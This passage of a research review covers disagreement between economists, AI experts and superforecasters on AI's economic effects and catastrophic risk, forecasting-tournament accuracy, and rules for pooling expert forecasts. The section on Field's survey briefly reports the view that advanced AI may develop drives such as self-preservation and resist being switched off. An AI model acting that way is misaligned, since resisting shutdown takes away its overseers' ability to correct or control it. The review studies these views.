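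The survey took eight hours on average. Participants first forecast how they expected the American economy to develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

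The groups actually expected almost the same economic growth, with median forecasts of 2.4% or 2.5% a year to 2030. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them.

They then asked what economists disagree about, AI's progress or its effects. They fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high growth forecasts, once for the economy overall and once for the rapid scenario. From these two curves, and the probability the economist gave to rapid progress, they worked out what the same person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Pooling all the curves gave one distribution, and they split its variance twice. The first split separated variation within a scenario from variation between scenarios, and the second separated each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement among economists. For growth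 to 2030 the result was:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues infer that economists disagree much more about what a given level of AI would do to growth than about how far AI will progress. The economists' written reasons fit this inference, since they are mostly about ageing populations, how slowly companies adopt new technology, and other economic matters.

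Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement adds little to the variance because their median growth forecast rises only from 2.0% with slow progress to 3.3% with rapid progress. The method also counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement within a scenario. Growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so this probably accounts for no more than two of the 16.1 points. Karger and colleagues add that some economists may have pictured different versions of the same scenario, which would also inflate the 16.1%.

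All of the disagreement in the table is among economists. A panel of economists alone would already have a wide range of views on AI's effect on growth.

### Where the groups part

Economists and AI experts differ more when they both assume rapid progress and look further ahead. These are their median forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario:

| Outcome in 2050 | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
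| Annual growth (average of previous five years) | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Adults working or looking for work | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 80% | 80% |

The two groups' growth forecasts differ greatly. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. The AI experts expect the country to be richer but workers to get a smaller share of the gain. The two groups barely differ on other measures.

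Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since only about 50 AI experts answered and the two groups' ranges overlap heavily. For growth, the median economist gave a range of 1% to 7%, and the median AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. The "AI experts" are also people from different disciplines who share an interest in AI, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of disciplinary training.

The 1.8-point gap in growth forecasts under rapid progress almost disappears from the overall forecasts because the groups consider rapid progress unlikely. Economists gave it an average probability of 14%, so the gap shifts the overall forecast by only a quarter of a point. This matters for risk panels, which spend much of their time on unlikely and extreme developments, because two fields can agree about the most likely future and still disagree about one in which AI becomes dangerous.

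### Views on catastrophic risk

Most evidence on catastrophic risk concerns differences within AI research. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In response to one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median, which implies that a minority gave very high figures and that people with broadly the same training disagree widely about the risk.

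The way a survey selects and questions people can affect their forecasts more than their field does. *Views on AI Existential Risk* also reports the answers of an audience at a public event at Harvard University, which averaged 50.5% before the discussion began. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, they answered more than two years after the researchers' survey, and the question was worded slightly differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

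Beliefs about AI progress also affect estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar median forecasts, 62% and 70%, for a less extreme event, an AI-driven incident by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%.

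People also seem to weigh a risk differently when it is outside their specialism. Saeri and colleagues let specialists choose their three top concerns from the full list, including risks whose severity they hadn't rated. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but only 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people who don't study them, though concern and severity aren't quite the same thing.

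### Field, familiarity or employer

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can switch off, and thought others were exaggerating the risks. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution.

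Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them ("AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic AI risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
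| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff differed by at most 0.43 points on any of the nine statements, while safety researchers differed from academics by a point or more on five of them. Specialising in AI safety might explain this pattern. Discipline doesn't explain much of it, since nearly everyone in the sample had a background in machine learning, and neither does working at a university rather than a company.

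The participants least worried about AI were also the least familiar with ideas like "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract reports even less awareness.) Field concludes that explaining such ideas is the place to start. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning methods.

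The sample is too small to settle the matter. The safety researchers' average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most had taken part in the same fellowship programme, which would tend to attract people who were already concerned and then teach them the same arguments. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that safety researchers may disagree with other computer scientists about catastrophe more than typical computer scientists disagree with typical economists.

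The evidence on employers is also incomplete. LEAP found no systematic difference between industry staff and the other groups, even though the heads of leading AI companies predict much faster progress than the median panellist. Employees of those companies were less likely than other invitees to respond, and those who did may not share their colleagues' views.

### What similar forecasts imply about errors

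Two forecasts of the same quantity differ by as much as their errors do, so LEAP's comparisons offer a rough check on the error correlations assumed for the illustrative panel, which were 0.5 within a field and 0.3 between fields. If those correlations applied to LEAP, two groups' average forecasts would typically be almost a standard deviation apart, and with 60 people in each group about 70% of the comparisons would be significant, but only 7.8% were. On these questions, errors are therefore probably almost as correlated between the groups as within them, and mixing the groups would improve accuracy little more than adding people from any one of them.

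When fields make similar forecasts, averaging them can correct only small errors, because the forecasts err in opposite directions only if the truth lies between them. If economists forecast 18%, computer scientists forecast 22% and the true figure is 20%, averaging removes an error of two points from each.

This reasoning applies only to the questions LEAP asked and the groups it recruited. Engineers and historians, for example, might still differ in useful ways when forecasting how governments would respond to an AI disaster.

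Forecasts that agree today may diverge later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists who expected AI's effects to go in the same direction but disagreed deeply about why. Some saw a bubble in high company valuations and the rush to build data centres, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without extra staff. A market crash would confirm the first view and force those who hold the second to revise their forecasts.

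## Accuracy of experts and mixed teams once outcomes are known

Similar forecasts have similar errors, but researchers can't tell how large those errors are, or whether mixed teams make smaller ones, until outcomes are known. The most direct evidence comes from social scientists who forecast changes in American society during the COVID-19 pandemic, some in single-discipline teams and others in mixed ones.

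### Two tournaments for social scientists

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two forecasting tournaments. Behavioural, social and data scientists formed their own teams and predicted up to 12 monthly measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main political party, political polarization, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts for the year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the six months from November 2020. Every team received the same historical data and could use any method.

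The Collaborative scored each forecast by its scaled error, which is its average error divided by the average month-to-month change in the historical data. If a measure usually moves by two points a month and a team is typically three points off, the scaled error is 1.5. A forecast with a score of 1 is as accurate as guessing each month, in the years before the pandemic, that the next month would be the same. In earlier large competitions among data scientists, the median score was 1.76.

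The social scientists' average score ranged from 1.04 to 5.92 across the 12 measures in the first tournament, and from 0.83 to 4.19 in the second. These scores make the forecasts look worse than they were, because the benchmark comes from calmer years. A fairer comparison is with three simple statistical methods that the Collaborative applied to the same data: repeating the historical average, extending a straight-line trend, and adding random changes like those of the past. The social scientists were clearly more accurate than all three methods on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. In the first tournament, they were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four measures.

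### How much the mix of disciplines mattered

The Collaborative concludes that scientists forecast more accurately if they were interdisciplinary, had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data.

The finding about interdisciplinary teams is reported in the least detail. It comes from a statistical model that relates forecast error to 14 characteristics of the team and its methods. In a chart of the results, being multidisciplinary makes the largest estimated contribution to accuracy. But the main article does not give the coefficient or its interval, and it does not define a multidisciplinary team. The methods section describes sorting teams into behavioural and social scientists or computer and data scientists, so "multidisciplinary" may mean a team that combined the two groups. If so, a team made up of a psychologist and a political scientist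 would not have counted as multidisciplinary.

The article does report coefficients for three other characteristics. A negative coefficient means a smaller error. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | 95% interval | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member had entered a forecasting tournament before | −0.35 | −0.69 to −0.01 | 1.0% |
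| A member had published on the topic | −0.26 | −0.44 to −0.08 | 0.7% |
| More complex statistical model | +0.14 | +0.02 to +0.26 | 1.0% |
| Multidisciplinary team | not printed | not printed | 0.9% at most |

The upper limit in the last row comes from the Collaborative's remark that only tournament experience and model complexity explained more than 0.9% of the variance. If half of the forecasts had come from multidisciplinary teams, 0.9% would mean that those teams were more accurate by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference could be larger if such teams were rare.

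Differences between the 12 measures mattered much more, accounting for most of the variance in error that the model could explain. All the characteristics together explained 4.3% of the total variance. Newer data also helped teams that entered both tournaments, which predicted the six months from November 2020 twice. Their average scaled error was 2.54 when they forecast in May 2020 and 1.99 once they had data from the first months of the pandemic, a reduction of 22%.

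The advantage of mixed teams could also be a fluke. If none of the 14 characteristics had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about an even chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

### Why self-formed teams cannot settle the question

These scientists chose their own teams. A psychologist who recruits a data scientist may be more ambitious than one who enters alone, or more willing to question their own judgment, and might have forecast well with any partner. The Collaborative's model adjusts for differences in team size, doctorates and previous experience, but not for talent or effort.

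A mix of disciplines may also be a sign of better methods. About half of the forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament these were no more accurate than the public's. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate. If mixed teams did well because one member knew how to model monthly data, an organiser should recruit for that skill, and a team of psychologists who had it might do just as well. The model includes "data scientists on the team" as a separate characteristic, to distinguish the effect of this skill from that of disciplinary diversity. But a team of psychologists and data scientists may count under both headings, which makes the result for multidisciplinary teams harder to interpret.

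A convincing test would randomly assign people to single-field and mixed teams of the same size and give every team the same questions. But it would cover only teams that agree on one forecast, not panels that average separate estimates.

### Whether a forecaster's field predicts accuracy

Mixing disciplines could reduce accuracy if people in some fields forecast much worse than those in others. Two older studies suggest that a forecaster's field makes little difference to accuracy, at least among academics and professional commentators.

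For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic affairs. Specialists in a region were hardly more accurate than experts on other subjects who answered the same questions. Professional background had very little to do with accuracy. Style of thinking mattered more, and people who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions did better than people who explained most events with one big theory. An organiser can't tell from a job title how someone thinks, and one person who draws on several fields may give a panel some of the variety it hopes to get from several people.

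The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested the role of discipline more directly in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid online workers to press two keys in turn as fast as possible and varied the incentive in 15 ways, such as by changing the rate of pay or giving money to charity. They asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to predict how hard people would work under each incentive. Forecasters' accuracy was not related to their field, academic rank or number of citations. The average of all the forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

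Mixing experts from equally accurate fields is safe, but how much it helps depends on how correlated their errors are. Knowing that economists and psychologists are equally accurate isn't enough to determine this, because they could be making the same mistakes or different ones of similar size.

Knowledge of the exact subject may still help a little. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, as the table shows. Teams that only felt sure of their expertise were not. The benefit was small enough that Tetlock, who used a different kind of question, could easily have missed it.

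### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of these forecasts was about AI. The best-known tournament that did cover it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In a summary of the AI forecasts written with the institute, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the summary also lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so the counts are probably swapped, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

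The participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the gap was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

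Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups. The institute's result is good evidence for pooling many forecasts, but it does not show that the pool should be mixed, because it does not separate the benefit of more people from that of different kinds of people. A large group of superforecasters alone might have gained as much.

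The kinds of questions asked also limit what we can conclude from the scores. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, so cautious forecasts scored well. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast probably did better than the no-change rule, although the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule. Skill on questions like these may not help much in forecasting sudden changes, which many AI risk panels have to consider.

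### Errors in the same direction

AI did change quickly. The table shows the average probabilities that participants gave in 2022 to what later happened on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
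| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were far off in the same direction. If each outcome counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. An equal average of the two groups' probabilities scores 0.69, which is only 0.01 better than the midpoint of their separate scores and clearly worse than the experts alone. Answering 50% every time would have given a better score of 0.25.

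Four related questions are too few to establish that experts are better judges of AI, and superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology. The institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI may owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it.

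The two groups erred in the same direction in each of these six examples, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the results.

This tournament compared people with subject knowledge to superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting record rather than their discipline. The results show that two groups chosen in very different ways can share a bias. A panel of computer scientists and economists could also share one, though the tournament did not test that combination.

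### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, does divide its experts by field, and one of its boldest questions has now been answered in substance. It concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each have a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert answered 10%, 20% and 60%.

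About a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof.

Mixing the fields would not have produced a much better forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that all categories of expert, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. For 2030, the median forecasts were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If the event counts as a "yes", a forecast of 20% will receive a Brier score of 0.64. Any mixture of the groups' medians would score about the same, because each median is about 20%.

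But the question's wording makes the forecasters look worse than they were. It counts a solution only when the Clay Institute credibly reports one. If a human team takes the credit, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the team probably could not have reached the result without it. The Clay Institute's own rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the one prize problem solved before 2025, this process took more than seven years. A solution from September 2026 will therefore almost certainly be recognized too late for the 2027 question, though it might be in time for the 2030 one.

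Some panellists gave low forecasts because of this delay. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A low forecast for 2030 could therefore have come from doubts about AI or about how quickly a committee would act. The 60% for 2040 is a better guide to what people thought AI could do, since the rules leave plenty of time by then. Even for 2040, a quarter of experts gave roughly 30% or less.

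The panellists' written reasons suggest that their forecasts depended on whom they trusted. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while people with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it. One low forecaster instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on the problems. A mathematician on the panel cited their own expertise to argue that current AI could not do such creative work. Hassabis's estimate was off by only a couple of months, although a rival company published the solution.

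This shows that even experts in a subject can be wrong about how soon a machine will master it. Adding more mathematicians would have helped only if they had also known what AI companies were working on. The result does not mean that panels should generally believe company leaders, who have an interest in making bold claims.

### Forecasts of longer tasks

A second LEAP question is about the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls a "time horizon". According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that links this time to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

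In the panel's eighth survey, which opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two.

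The final figure will probably be well above all three. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May would have passed 3.5 hours before the middle of June. METR also reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, but that figure is for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the forecasts.

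This survey reports results for the experts as one group. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of LEAP's participants as more outcomes become known. So far, the panel's record shows only that experts from different fields and superforecasters made similar forecasts about AI in mathematics, that experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts about AI in software, and that AI then advanced faster in both areas than most of them had expected.

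### Biologists who had to forecast AI

Assessing some risks requires knowledge from two fields. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems.

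Most of the experts thought that AI would not be this capable until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched a top team on the test. By the experts' own reasoning, their estimate of the biological risk should therefore have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Their mistake about AI had made it about five times too low, whether or not they were right about the biology.

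This is a stronger argument for a second discipline than anything in the tournament scores. Virologists know what a malicious amateur would struggle with in a laboratory, but they have no special insight into how fast AI will improve. An organiser could ask each group only about the part it knows and combine the answers. Each field would then supply a different input, so the benefit wouldn't depend on their errors cancelling out.

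AI specialists might not have corrected the mistake. The experts in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI, and no one knows whether including a few of them would have moved the biologists' dates far enough. The institute and SecureBio settled the question by testing a model. When a panel's estimate depends on what AI can do today, testing a model probably improves the estimate more than adding another panellist does.

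### An eightfold gap over extinction

Experts and superforecasters had similar records on short-run questions but disagreed sharply about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

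*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" even though participants argued for months and were rewarded for persuading others, so a lack of discussion is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

A follow-up survey helps to locate the disagreement. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Between 21 and 23 AI experts and 78 superforecasters gave these median answers:

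| Chance of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 to 1 |
| By 2100, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 to 1 |
| By 2200, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 to 1 |

Most of the gap remains when both groups assume that powerful AI is coming, so they can't be disagreeing mainly about whether it will arrive. The gap shrinks a good deal when they consider an additional century, perhaps because superforecasters expect any disaster to take longer. The teams' written arguments partly fit this explanation. Sceptics stressed that killing everyone, including people in very remote places, would be difficult in practice, and that humans would probably defend themselves. Those who were more worried replied that AI might improve itself rapidly and might need to succeed only once. The expert sample is small, however,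 and the wording of the extinction question changed slightly between the tournament and the survey.

Past accuracy doesn't show which group is right, because it was almost unrelated to participants' views on long-run risk. Answering the 38 scored questions may require different skills from judging long-run risk. The questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities, may also be too few to identify the better forecasters.

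Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts, seems to give the sceptics only weak support. Among the fifth of participants with the best scores, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters, but that group included only five experts. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

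Despite their disagreement, both groups gave the largest share to preventing AI catastrophes when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

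## Pooling and weighting the judgments of different disciplines

When panel members disagree, the rule for combining their answers can change the result as much as adding or removing a discipline. The 2022 tournament's two median estimates of extinction risk from AI were 3% and 0.38%. Their plain average is 1.7%, and their geometric mean is 1.1%. The usual rule is a linear pool, a plain or weighted average of the members' probabilities. A linear pool can be badly calibrated even if every member is well calibrated.

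### How averaging changes calibration

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that pooling the judgments of calibrated experts in this way can only make calibration worse, but that an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts' judgments can be better calibrated than the individual experts.

Disagreement explains both results. Suppose each member forecasts a quantity, such as next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud, by giving a central estimate and a range around it. If the organiser averages these distributions, the pool covers everyone's range, so disagreement widens it:

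pool's stated variance = members' average stated variance + disagreement

Disagreement here means the variance of the members' central estimates. By the error identity, the pool's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the disagreement. If members are calibrated, their stated variance matches their squared error on average over many questions, and the pool's stated variance exceeds its squared error by twice the disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives the same factor of two for a wider family of scoring rules.

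| Members | Members' stated variance | Members' squared error | Disagreement | Pool's stated variance | Pool's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 75 |
| Overconfident | 50 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

In the second row, the disagreement exactly offsets the members' overconfidence. A more varied panel with equally skilled and equally overconfident members and a disagreement of 40 would have a stated variance of 90 and a squared error of 60, so it would be more accurate but underconfident.

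In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 530 experts from 49 studies and found that about three-quarters would fail a standard test of calibration. Hora's data from training exercises suggest that a small panel captures most of the benefit of pooling, since calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six and only modestly after that.

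Organisers can lose this benefit by averaging the experts' figures instead of their distributions. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the end points produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that pools made this way failed the calibration test in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the figures may still suit calibrated forecasters. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* finds that, under certain conditions, it gives ranges that are narrower than those from averaging the distributions (the linear pool) but not overconfident.

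The central estimate also depends on whether the organiser averages the experts' medians or pools their probability distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as pooling the distributions with equal weights did.

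How a panel's estimates are pooled matters more when its members disagree a lot. In 40 panels of at least ten experts, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that greater disagreement went with better-calibrated experts but less accurate averages of their median estimates. Neither relationship was strong. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that more experts and more diversity make averaged point estimates worse but help when experts give probability distributions. The 2025 analysis measured diversity by how much experts disagreed, not by their disciplines. Still, the organiser of a mixed panel should ask for ranges instead of single best guesses, especially for quantities with no upper limit, such as deaths or financial losses. One extreme estimate distorts an average of probabilities less, because no probability can exceed 100%.

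### Combining different evidence

A linear pool also takes no account of whether members used the same evidence. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. An engineer studies test results, an economist studies how companies are adopting AI, and each finds evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each therefore arrives at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the average is also 80%. That is the right answer if they read the same report. But if the two sets of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds by four twice, reaching 16 to 1, or 94%.

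Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. One method raises the odds to a power. For example, squaring odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, the odds that two independent sources justify. Ranjan and Gneiting introduced another method in 2010, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends it. This method passes the average through a curve with two adjustable parameters. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the average unchanged, and setting both to 3 raises an average of 80% to 94%.

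Extremizing does harm when the members share their evidence. Suppose that each expert always answers 80% or 20%, and is calibrated. These are the average Brier scores from squaring the odds of the average, compared with leaving it alone:

| Evidence | Plain average | Extremized |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.131 | 0.118 |
| Identical | 0.160 | 0.180 |

In this example, unnecessary extremizing reduces accuracy more than justified extremizing improves it. The right correction is often partial. If the engineer and the economist start from even odds, share a source that doubles them, and each have a private source that doubles them again, each will still say 80%. Counting the shared source once gives combined odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%.

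Pooled forecasts from people in different disciplines may need less extremizing than their job titles suggest, because the forecasters may rely on some of the same information. LEAP, for example, gives all its panellists the same background data with each question. An organiser can roughly gauge the overlap by asking members which sources most affected their answers.

Extremizing a pooled forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose the starting estimate for a catastrophe is 1%, and two experts with independent evidence each raise it to 4%. Each has roughly quadrupled the odds, so the combined estimate should be about 15%. Squaring the odds of their average instead gives 0.17%, which is lower than the starting estimate even though both experts raised it. The correction has to push away from the probability that people would have given without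 their special evidence, and experts on AI risk disagree about that probability too. An organiser could fit the correction to past forecasts with known outcomes, but forecasts of long-run AI risk don't have any yet.

Other adjustments affect minority views. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes a pool that drops some forecasts before averaging the rest. If it drops the most extreme ones, a mixed panel could lose its only virologist's forecast because it differs from the others. The University of York's *Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds* describes a method with the opposite aim, the "skew-adjusted extremized mean", which is meant to identify small groups of especially well-informed forecasters. This method suits a panel in which experts from one discipline have relevant knowledge that the others lack, provided that it can distinguish those experts from people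 whose views are merely unusual.

### Cooke's classical model, step by step

Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out how Cooke's classical model calculates the weights.

Each expert's low, middle and high figures for a test question mark off four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst compares these shares with the actual ones by calculating

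2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The analyst then finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a result at least this bad. (For this, the model uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability is the calibration score, and it falls very quickly as experts become overconfident. These are the scores for four experts who each answered 20 questions:

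| Expert | True values in each interval, from lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The next score, for information, measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution that covers all the experts' answers plus a margin on either side. Narrower ranges score higher, and doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of an expert's 90% range.

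An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. For example, if experts B, C and D have information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2, B could still get 80% of the weight, C 20%, and D, who gave the narrowest ranges, less than 0.1%. Calibration matters most in this model, and information mainly separates experts with similar calibration.

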